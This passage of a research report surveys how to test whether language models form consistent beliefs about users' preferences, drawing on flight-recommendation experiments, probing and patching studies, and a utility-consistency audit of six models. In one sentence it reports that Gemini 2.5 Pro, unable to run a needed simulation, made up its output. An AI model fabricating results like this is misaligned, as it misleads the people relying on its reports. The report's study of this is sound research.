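For state consistency, the tester averages Δ over pairs of histories in the same state, and a coherent model scores about zero. For state distinction, the tester averages Δ over pairs in different states and compares the result with the distance between the ideal observer's predictions. The ideal predictions after one cheap choice and after one fast choice are 0.43 apart. A score of 0.10 on that pair means the model's predictions depend too little on the choice, and a score of 0.80 means they depend too much on it.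 The tester also has to check the direction of the difference, because Δ measures only its size. A model that predicted fast choices for bargain hunters and cheap choices for hurried travellers could still get the size exactly right.

### If everyone wants the cheapest flight

The easiest way for a model to pass a test of state consistency is to ignore the user. A model that gives the cheapest flight a probability of 0.9 whatever the traveller has done before passes for the same reason as the Connect-4 predictor that ignored the board. Such a model is plausible. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that language models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

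Many menus won't expose the model's error either. If one flight costs $200 and takes four hours, and the other costs $350 and takes seven, a bargain hunter and a hurried traveller will both take the $200 flight. To expose the error, a tester needs a *separating menu*, a set of options from which two different users would choose differently, such as a nine-hour flight at $200 and a four-hour flight at $350. After the traveller has chosen a long run of fast options, the ideal observer predicts that she will take the $350 flight, but the model still predicts that she will take the $200 one.

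For example, the flight experiments in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) included a simulated user who strongly preferred early departures, slightly preferred short flights, and didn't care about price. In two of the sets of flights shown to this user, the preferred flight was also the cheapest, so those choices could equally have come from someone who wanted the lowest price. A third set distinguished the two preferences, because the user chose a 6 a.m. flight for $370 over a 10 p.m. flight for $280. Of the people who played the assistant, 60% recommended the $280 flight.

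A tester can search for such menus. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had GPT-4 propose several yes-or-no questions for a shopper. They picked the question whose answer would leave the least uncertainty, on average, about which product the shopper wanted. In 150 small shopping tasks, three questions chosen this way identified the product more reliably than four questions from either of two simpler methods.

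The same calculation works for menus. In the world of three travellers, the observer starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which kind of traveller a user is. The user's choice between a cheap flight and a fast one reduces that by about 0.35 bits on average. If one flight is both cheaper and faster and everyone would take it, the choice doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. A model can therefore score high accuracy on a test set full of such menus, but the score is almost no evidence of whether it can tell people apart.

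### Changing tastes, noisy choices and unknown states

An obvious objection to all this is that people change. If the traveller took cheap flights as a student and takes fast ones now that she has a job, the order of her choices is evidence, and a model that ignored it would be making a mistake. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) gives a simple rule for an observer who trusts old evidence less:

$$p_t(\theta) \propto p(D_t \mid \theta) \, \big[p_{t-1}(\theta)\big]^{\gamma}$$

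Here θ is the kind of user, D_t is the latest evidence, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the earlier belief keeps. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule. With γ = 0.5, our three-traveller observer would predict the cheap flight with probability 0.40 after "cheap, then fast" and 0.60 after "fast, then cheap". As γ approaches 0, these predictions approach 0.29 and 0.71. So the model that gave 0.30 and 0.70 would be nearly ideal for a traveller whose latest choice is the only one that still matters.

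Models seem to discount in this way. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested them on dice rolls and similar random processes whose true probabilities shifted over time, and found that a rule with γ below 1 described their updates better than ordinary Bayes' rule did. The amount of forgetting varied a lot between models. Whether forgetting counts as a fault depends on how quickly the world changes, so a tester can't score it without first settling that rate.

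The tester can fix the user's tastes and tell the model that they are fixed, or let them change at a known rate and compare the model's predictions with those of an observer who knows that rate. Dating every choice in the prompt avoids the need for either. Shuffling the dated entries doesn't change the evidence, however much the user's tastes have changed, so the model's predictions should stay the same.

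*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shows how much order can matter with real shoppers' histories. It randomly reordered customers' past video game purchases, then had a recommender built on a small language model rank 20 products. The average ranking score barely changed, from 0.598 in the original order to 0.596 (1 is perfect), but the score varied over a range of 0.211 from one order to another. For SASRec, a conventional recommender, the range was 0.062, and only part of the gap can come from SASRec's lower average score of 0.296. Some of this sensitivity could be a legitimate response to changing tastes. But if the model were using order to follow those changes, one would expect chronological order to reliably give the best rankings, and it didn't.

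Noisy choices don't prevent testing, because the definition compares probabilities, but the tester needs more samples. A traveller who takes the cheap flight on Monday and the fast one on Tuesday hasn't broken any rule, and neither has a model that fails to predict the switch. Noise also changes which histories are equivalent. If people never make mistakes, choosing a $200 flight over an otherwise identical one shows that the traveller doesn't prefer higher prices, whether the alternative cost $210 or $600. If people do make mistakes, and make them more often when the stakes are small, the two choices provide different evidence.

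The most serious objection is that nobody has a true model of human preferences to show which histories lead to the same state. Testers don't need one for reordered histories. If a user's tastes are fixed and each choice depends only on those tastes and the options in front of her, the order of the choices doesn't affect what they reveal about her, whatever kinds of user exist and however common they are. Statisticians call such evidence *exchangeable*. A model with odd beliefs about people can still pass this test, and failures are informative even if the tester's own beliefs are wrong. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used a related property to show that leading models of the time didn't treat exchangeable data as an exact Bayesian would.

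Reordering covers only a small part of the definition, however. To find histories with different contents that lead to the same state, or to know how far apart two states should be, the tester needs an ideal observer. In practice, this requires simulated users whose true preferences the experimenter has set, and results about them don't automatically apply to real users.

### The flight experiment

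Qiu and colleagues built such a world. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which the user prefers. Each simulated user gives each of the four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users. Some of them always make the same choices as another user, because doubling every weight never changes which flight is picked. By the definition above, an assistant has no reason to tell such users apart. Removing the 80 duplicates leaves at most 544 users whom their choices could distinguish.

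The *Bayesian Assistant* is the ideal observer for this world, a program that starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out those who wouldn't have made the observed choice. Its state is the set of users it hasn't ruled out, just as the state in the seating puzzles was the set of arrangements still possible. Suppose three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest. This choice rules out the same users whether the prices were $100, $200 and $300 or $450, $700 and $900, so a coherent assistant should make the same predictions in both cases.

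After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

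The best of the eight models was only as accurate after five rounds as the Bayesian Assistant was after one. Most models barely improved after the first round. Giving Gemma 30 rounds instead of five didn't help, nor did asking it to reason step by step or giving it more informative menus, although the Bayesian Assistant was almost perfect with the most informative ones. This looks like a failure of state distinction, in which the model treated different users in much the same way whatever they did.

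Gemma also had trouble using information about the user's preferences to choose a flight. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user in words, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. When they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, the best flight according to those ratings matched its direct recommendation in only 46% of cases.

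The researchers then trained three small models further in two ways. In *oracle teaching*, a model learned to reproduce the user's true choices. In *Bayesian teaching*, it learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. They also tested the trained models on two tasks outside this training, one about hotels and one about real products from an online shop. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

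| Model and task | Before | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
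| Qwen 2.5 7B, shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The Bayesian Assistant is often wrong, yet it is a better teacher than an oracle that is always right. In the first round nobody could know the user's true choice, so a model trained to reproduce it learns to guess things the evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations depend only on information the model has also seen. Random mistakes didn't give the same benefit. When the researchers had an oracle teacher recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, the resulting model reached only 45%.

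The transfer to shopping is impressive because nobody can write down an ideal observer for that task. But it was incomplete, since models trained directly on shopping did better, reaching 81% to 84%. For Qwen, the advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching on shopping was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't establish state consistency. A model could be right 76% of the time and still change its recommendation when the same evidence arrives in a different order. However, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues later found that shuffling the rounds didn't significantly change the taught models' accuracy (*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, 2026).

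The results changed when 500 real people played the user. The original models now did well from the start, but still didn't improve as they saw more choices. Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, so a model could do well by guessing what people usually want. To check this, the researchers tested Gemma on simulated users with the preferences the participants had stated. Its accuracy was around 60%, compared with 37% on the full range of users. Its ability to learn about an individual hadn't changed, so testing it only on typical customers would have made it seem much better at understanding them than it was.

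The ideal observer was also less reliable with real people, whose choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single careless choice can make it permanently rule out the right answer. When the researchers made simulated users choose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma after Bayesian teaching was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned from. A test that scored Gemma by its distance from the Bayesian Assistant would have counted this greater accuracy as a fault. The ideal observer in a state test therefore has to include a realistic model of human error.

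### What reasoning changes

These models are all old now, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer ones, with and without such reasoning, on two tasks that don't involve preferences. In one, the model plays Twenty Questions to identify an animal. In the other, it classifies an invented protein into one of eight classes, using the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the initial probability of each class and the exact probabilities that link classes to results.

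Without reasoning, every model's beliefs drifted far from the correct ones after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the models gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal observer that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals and matched the ideal observer on the simpler protein problems. On harder protein problems, which have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the output. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal observer.

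Much of the shortfall in the flight experiment may therefore have come from too little calculation, which current models can overcome. But the protein task gives the model the information that is hard to work out when predicting a person. An assistant has to infer for itself what kinds of traveller there are, how common each kind is and how often they make mistakes. If it gets these wrong, its predictions will be bad even if its arithmetic is perfect.

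Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, for example that an event can't be less likely than a narrower event it includes. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma's in one scenario out of 30. A model can keep its answers consistent when it can see the earlier ones. In a test of state consistency it can't see them, because the two histories have to be in separate conversations. Two sessions with the same traveller are also separate, unless the assistant carries something over from one to the next.

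## Whether the model holds a belief about the user or only answers correctly

When a trained model recommends the right flight, its answer doesn't show whether it worked out what the user wants or reached the recommendation some other way. In this section, a *belief* about a user is a set of probabilities over what she might want, such as a 60% chance that she strongly dislikes high prices.

The weakest claim about such a belief is that a researcher can read it from the model's internal activity. A stronger claim is that the model uses the belief, so that a different belief would lead to different recommendations. The strongest is that the model consistently picks the flight that would be best if the belief were true. The weaker claims can be true without the stronger ones. If a traveller says she is a student, that word leaves traces in the model's internal activity whether or not they affect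 how the model ranks her flights.

### Reading and overwriting activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which make up the model's internal activity. To *probe* the model, a researcher records this activity for many conversations in which some quantity is known, then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the quantity from the activity. The researcher then tests the formula on new conversations.

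A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the network's activations can recover the information. But the researcher built that formula, and the network may compute nothing similar from the same activations. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it could be present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers overwrite some of its activity while it is working and let the calculation continue, a method called *patching*. For example, they could record activity from conversations with travellers who want short flights and insert it into a conversation with a bargain hunter. If the model then recommends the shorter flight, the inserted activity influenced the choice. Researchers also need to try a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter an answer.

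### Four requirements

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied both methods to the flight task, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They compared the two versions that Qiu and colleagues had trained, one with Bayesian teaching (the *Bayes-trained* model) and one with oracle teaching (the *answer-trained* model). The training was otherwise the same.

They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker. It should make the same recommendations as the Bayesian Assistant, its activity should contain the Assistant's beliefs, its recommendations should depend on those beliefs, and it should derive its choices from them in the way the Assistant does. A model could meet only the first requirement, because many different beliefs about a traveller lead to recommending the same flight.

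On conversations held out from training, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time and the answer-trained model 69%. The original Gemma was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Shuffling the first four rounds of the conversations or replacing one of the user's choices with a random one did not significantly change agreement for either trained model. Replacing three choices lowered agreement for both.

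A model's average agreement can stay the same when the evidence is reordered, even if individual recommendations change. If a model agrees with the Assistant 84% of the time in each order, as many as 32% of its recommendations could differ between the two orders.

The two models also made different kinds of mistake. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The answer-trained model gave them 48% and 26%, so it put more probability on flights that the evidence counted against. Its uncertainty also followed the Assistant's less closely, with a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.61 for the Bayes-trained model.

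For the second requirement, the researchers trained probes to predict the Assistant's belief about each feature of a flight, which consists of probabilities for the five possible weights. They measured error as a divergence, with zero meaning a perfect match. A probe that gave all five weights equal probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The best probes scored 0.25 on the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 on the answer-trained one. On the original Gemma, they did little better than equal probabilities. All three models read the same text, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference. Both trained models therefore contain much of the relevant belief.

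But the model's choice probabilities were no closer to the Assistant's in conversations where the probe recovered the belief more accurately. One would expect this if the model did not use the belief, but it could also happen if the model used the belief and made its errors later, when comparing flights.

### Replacing the belief

To build a replacement belief, such as a strong liking for long flights, the researchers took the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held that belief most strongly and averaged the model's activity over them. If h is the activity in the current conversation and v is this average, the patched activity is

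$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha v$$

with α set to 0.5. They made the same change to the Assistant's belief and recalculated its recommendation, which showed what the model ought to do. In 31% to 38% of conversations, depending on the belief, the Assistant switched to another flight. In the rest, the same flight was still best.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two percentages, the switches the model made out of those it should have made and the recommendations it kept out of those it should have kept. A model that never switched would score 0.5. In one trial used to choose the settings, the Bayes-trained model made 82% of the switches it should have made and kept 85% of the recommendations it should have kept, for a score of 0.83.

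Across all features, the Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Replacing the belief worked only around the layers where probes could first read it. In later layers the probes could still read the belief, but replacing it did nothing, so a network can still carry information in layers where it no longer uses it.

The answer-trained model is therefore the clearest example here of a model that answers accurately but hasn't been shown to use a belief about the user. It agrees with the Assistant twice as often as guessing would, and its activity contains much of the right belief, but replacing that belief hardly moves its recommendations in the right direction. However, the researchers chose which layers and tokens to patch by testing the Bayes-trained model, so the answer-trained model might use its belief at other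 layers or tokens.

The result also depends on the model. The patch had a weaker effect on a Bayes-trained Llama 3.1 8B, and the score was close to 0.5 on a Bayes-trained Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet that Qwen model also agreed with the Assistant more often than its answer-trained counterpart, and its belief was readable too. Either it makes good recommendations in a different way, or this kind of patch doesn't work well on it.

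### From a belief to a choice

For the last requirement, the researchers took the beliefs their probes had read from each model and did the rest of the calculation themselves. Suppose a probe gives a 60% chance that the traveller's weight on price is −1 and a 40% chance that it is −0.5, so the average is −0.8. Let her average weight on duration be −0.3. On the task's scale from 0 to 1, flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, flight B has 0.6 and 0.3, and they are otherwise identical. Then

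$$A: -0.8(0.2) - 0.3(0.9) = -0.43, \qquad B: -0.8(0.6) - 0.3(0.3) = -0.57$$

and this belief favours A.

| Measure | Answer-trained | Bayes-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the model's own recommendations with the Assistant | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Divergence of the decoded belief (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy after replacing the belief | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Agreement when an explicit calculation uses the decoded belief | 0.78 | 0.86 |

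The explicit calculation improved on the Bayes-trained model's own recommendations by only 0.02. That model already does about as well as its readable beliefs allow, and it mostly needs better beliefs to improve further. The answer-trained model gained 0.09, so its network contains useful information about the traveller that its recommendations don't reflect. The pattern was similar for Llama, with gains of 0.03 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.10 for the answer-trained one. But for Qwen the gains were 0.07 and 0.06, so Bayesian teaching doesn't always produce a model that uses all the information it contains.

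A probe trained on the Assistant's beliefs does the calculation outside the network. The 0.78 therefore shows what someone could do with the answer-trained model's activity, but not that the network ever assembles that information into a belief.

Swapping beliefs between the models gave further evidence that the models use beliefs differently. The Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised the answer-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77. The answer-trained model's beliefs lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61.

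Even the Bayes-trained model doesn't seem to keep a running summary of the traveller. The researchers restricted which earlier tokens the model could use. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model had to pass its conclusions from one round to the next, but only to 0.68 when it could look back at all the earlier rounds at the end. The model apparently works out much of what it needs from the whole history when it has to choose. The preference state defined earlier describes which predictions a history justifies, and a model can make those predictions without storing the state in any one place.

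### When the wording gives the answer away

Tsvilodub and colleagues could compare each trained model with the original Gemma, but much of the other evidence that models form a picture of their users has no such comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the inferences a model makes about its user the *user model*. It looked for them by having a model fill in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about someone who had mentioned, for instance, lifting heavy weights. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy.

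Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) asked how much of that accuracy was possible without the language model. Garg trained simple classifiers on the same conversations, using only the words, word pairs and short strings of letters that appeared in them. Such a classifier's score is the *floor*, and a probe is evidence of anything beyond these text features only to the extent that it scores above the floor.

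| Attribute | Guessing the commonest answer | Wording alone | Published probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Every published score in the table lies within the margin of error of the floor. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues had used to steer the model, scored slightly below the floor. The scores are this close because two language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording reflected the attribute by design. Some of the clues came from the writing style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%.

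These probes therefore can't establish that the model has a picture of its user. Garg adds that they can't rule it out either, because that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Some probes do pass the check. In Othello, a classifier that used only who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips, identified a square's state 81% of the time. A probe that labelled discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent reached 99%, so that network does contain information about the flips.

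Methods other than probes also have this problem. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a recommender that works from written profiles of its users. The profiles formed well-separated groups in the model's activity. These groups followed the language of the profiles, though one could easily mistake them for groups of people with similar tastes. As a result, the groups matched the genre each of 1,500 users had mostly reviewed (romance, crime or action) no better than chance.

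### A belief that researchers can write

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a summary of the user that they could both read from the network and write back into it, which is a stricter standard than readability alone. They first had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, political orientation and trust in AI. They treated the model's probabilities for the answers as its beliefs, whether or not they were true of the user.

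A second copy of the same model then received the questions without the conversation. The method learns two matrices, A and B, while leaving both copies of the model unchanged:

$$v = A\,h_{\text{first}}, \qquad h'_{\text{second}} = h_{\text{second}} + B\,v$$

A compresses the first copy's activity into a summary v of 128 numbers, a thirty-second of the original size, and B adds that summary to the second copy's activity. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible. The second copy does not receive the conversation, so any information it has about this user must come through v.

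The researchers could read attributes from the summary almost as well as from the full activity, and the summary worked much better for changing the model's answers. To measure this second use, they tried to change the model's answer about one attribute, for example from low income to high, and counted how often they succeeded.

| Share of answers changed | Using the summary | Using the full activity | Random change |
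|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

This is strong evidence that the summary affects what Llama says about its user. The effect is clear but weaker in the other two models, and Qwen's answers often changed after a random disturbance. The changes were also imprecise, as changing one belief in Llama altered an average of 37% of its answers about the other attributes. Some of these side effects may be reasonable, since income and education are related in real people, but having so many makes the model's picture of its user hard to edit safely.

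Holmov and colleagues also found support for Garg's worry about artificial conversations. With Llama, probes trained on prompts in which users state an attribute outright scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts. They scored 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34.

The main test of writing used the same kind of multiple-choice question as the training. The researchers also showed a few examples of changed stories and recommendations, and found that changing the user's apparent intentions affected how often Llama refused harmful requests. They had no ideal observer with which to calculate how much a belief about income should change a choice between two flights. The method therefore supports the claim that models use beliefs about users, but it doesn't test whether they turn those beliefs into choices consistently.

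Even clear evidence that a network uses information about a user may not be evidence of a belief. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked for five film recommendations. The more the internal activity differed within a pair, the more the recommendations differed, with correlations of up to 0.87. In Qwen3 8B, removing the part of the activity associated with race lowered the share of race-associated films by up to 13 percentage points, while removing a random part had almost no effect. But a mention of Kwanzaa could make a model more likely to recommend certain films because the topics are related, without any inference about who is asking. Yan and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

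### Liking a task and recognising it

Probes that predict a model's own choices face a similar difficulty. If a model tends to choose mathematics tasks, a probe can predict its choices by detecting mathematics, without finding anything that represents how much the model favours a task. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* addressed this by keeping the task fixed and changing the persona making the choice.

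The researchers had two models make many choices between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. Probes then predicted the utilities of new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. They did better than text-based probes, which were trained on a separate model's encoding of the text. When the researchers told the model in a prompt that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks rose as the model chose them more often. When they gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe switched to scoring harmful tasks above harmless ones. The text-based probe didn't reverse, so a description of the conversation was not enough to explain the change.

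The researchers steered Gemma by pushing the activity for one task along the probe's direction and the activity for the other task against it. Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time when the steering favoured it, and about 1% of the time when the steering favoured the other task. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described a shift of only about 17 percentage points. In Qwen, where the probe predicted preferences better, similar steering had no comparable effect.

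These results don't show what either model believes about a user, and playing a persona is different from serving a user. But the same design would work for a travel assistant. Researchers could keep the flights fixed, change the evidence about the traveller, and check whether the model's internal activity for each flight depends on her preferences or only on the flight.

### Why the answers still matter

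Evidence from inside the network is most useful for deciding how to repair a model. An assistant may recommend the wrong flight because it represents the traveller's preferences incorrectly, or because it represents them correctly but doesn't use them in its answer. The answer looks the same either way, but the repair differs. The model needs to learn about users better in the first case, and to make better use of the information it already has in the second. Collecting this evidence requires access to the network's activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants.

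Examining a model's internals still requires a standard of correctness. Tsvilodub and colleagues could say what the model should believe, and what should follow from that belief, only because the flight task has an ideal observer. Nobody has a fully reliable one for real travellers.

An internal measurement can also hide the incoherence a tester is looking for. Before training their summary, Holmov and colleagues asked about each attribute at least four times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and averaged the results. On average, 72% to 78% of a model's answers matched its most common answer about the same user. They regard this as stable, but choosing at random between two options on four questions would give about 69%. Averaging produces a single set of probabilities, although the model's separate answers about that user often conflict. A user who asks only once gets one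 of those separate answers, which may depend on how she words the question.

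## Reaching the same comparison by different routes

A traveller choosing between two flights can ask an assistant to compare them directly, or ask how each compares with a third flight and use those answers to compare the two herself. If the assistant has one coherent picture of her preferences, both methods should give the same answer.

In the taxi tests, a detour pushed the model off its expected path to see whether it could still reach the destination. Preference tests can use two similar kinds of detour. In a *questioner's detour*, the user's wishes stay the same, but the tester reaches a comparison through intermediate options or a different type of question. A coherent assistant gives the same answer as it would without the detour. In a *user's detour*, the user makes an unexpected choice or reverses a stated wish, and a coherent assistant changes its predictions by the right amount.

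### Adding up dollar differences

Let d(a, b) be the assistant's average answer, in dollars, when a tester asks how much better offer b is than offer a for this traveller. A negative answer means b is worse, and a comparison followed backwards, from b to a, counts as −d(a, b). A *cycle* is a series of comparisons that starts and ends at the same offer. The answers sum to zero around every cycle exactly when some utility function U satisfies d(a, b) = U(b) − U(a) for every comparison.

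One direction is quick. If U exists, then around a cycle from a₀ through a₁, a₂ and so on to aₖ = a₀,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(a_{j-1}, a_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[U(a_j) - U(a_{j-1})\big] = U(a_k) - U(a_0) = 0$$

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For the other direction, suppose every cycle sums to zero. Pick any offer r, set U(r) = 0, and let U(a) be the total of the answers along a route from r to a. The choice of route doesn't matter, since going out along one route and back along another makes a cycle, so the two totals must be equal. A route to a followed by the step to b is also a route to b, so U(b) = U(a) + d(a, b), as required. Starting from a different offer only adds the same constant to every value.

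Suppose the assistant rates B as $60 better than A, M as $50 better than A, and B as $30 better than M. The route through M puts B $80 above A, which is $20 more than the direct comparison. No utility function fits all three ratings. The closest one, by least squares, assigns A, M and B the values $0, $43.33 and $66.67, and misses each rating by $6.67.

A test that checked only which offer is better would miss this inconsistency, because all three answers fit the same ranking of B first, M second and A third. But if the airline raises B's price by $70, the direct answer implies that the traveller should take A, while the route through M implies that she should still take B.

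A tester can also change the type of question. In the report's opening example, the traveller's maximum prices implied that the five-hour flight was $30 better, while the answer to the direct question implied that it was $25 worse, a gap of $55.

### An audit of six models

Ford and colleagues ran both comparisons on six models in July 2026. They wrote short preference statements, such as a wish to keep the fare low, with three each for flights, apartments and hotels. For each statement, the models answered questions about maximum prices and about price changes. Each model answered 300 different questions 15 times each in separate calls, for a total of 4,500 calls per model.

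The *global test* checks whether one utility function can explain all the average answers for one statement. It fits a separate dollar value to each item, without assuming how that value depends on features such as duration. Some error always remains because answers vary from call to call, so the researchers simulated 2,000 sets of answers that came from a single utility function but varied as much as the real ones, and checked whether the real error was unusually large by comparison. After a correction for running nine tests per model, five of the models failed all nine and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

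The other two tests help locate the problem. P1, the path test, compares a direct answer with the sum of the steps along a route through an intermediate offer. P2, the query-type test, compares the direct answer with the difference between two maximum prices, after subtracting the listed prices. Each model faced 96 path comparisons and 48 query-type comparisons. A comparison failed if the gap was too large to attribute to sampling noise at the 95% level. A *supported reversal* is a stricter result, in which the two methods clearly favour opposite offers.

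| Model | P1 failed | P2 failed | P2 supported reversals | Best-fit error, flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
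| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The best-fit error is the typical gap between a model's average answers and the closest single utility function, measured as a percentage of the listed prices.

Failure rates are a poor way to rank the models. Qwen has the lowest failure rates, and its 6.2% on the path test is barely above the 5% expected by chance. Yet its errors on flights and hotels are the largest in the table. Its answers probably vary so much from call to call that the tests can't separate most of its gaps from noise. Opus has the highest failure rate on the path test, but its best-fit error for apartments is only 1.6%. A model whose answers vary little can fail a strict test over a difference of a few dollars. For someone building a travel assistant, the size of the errors and the number of reversals matter more than the failure rate.

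The hotel figures also need some care. Each hotel fit had only three adjustable values (one for each star rating) to explain 23 questions, while each flight fit had 19 for 38 questions. A fit with fewer free values leaves more error. The hotel offers also combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, which produced strange offers such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night. A model might reasonably infer that such a room has other merits, and would then be treating the price as evidence about the room as well as a cost. The audit assumes this does not happen. Ford and colleagues themselves warn against reading the difference between domains as a controlled comparison.

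Changing the type of question causes more trouble than adding a stop, plausibly because the question about a maximum price lists no prices. A model may answer that question from what such flights usually cost, and the other from the fares it is shown. The audit wasn't designed to find the cause.

Longer routes tend to produce larger mismatches. In a smaller experiment, the researchers took four changes to a single feature, such as travel time, and split each into more and more steps. With two steps, the sum differed from the direct answer by an average of 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it differed by 10.5% to 36.2%. Rounding could cause this. If a four-hour saving is worth $80, each of its 16 quarter-hours should be worth $5, and a model that values each at $10 will reach a total of $160. Four changes are too few to establish how the error grows in general.

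The audit used no human data, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. Framing also affects the maximum prices people state. Ford and colleagues argue that designers need to know whether models contradict themselves more than the people they stand in for. Nobody has measured that with these questions. The audit also used separate calls, so the models couldn't see their earlier answers. It assumes that utility is linear in money, so an assistant that took a traveller's limited budget into account could fail the audit for a good reason.

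### When the user reverses a wish

In all of those questions, the preference statement stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when a user contradicts herself. In their benchmark, PrefEval, a user states a preference, talks about other things, and then asks a question whose obvious answer would violate that preference. Unless the prompt reminded them to consider the user's preferences, most models did badly at this in 2025, with accuracy usually below 10% after ten turns of conversation.

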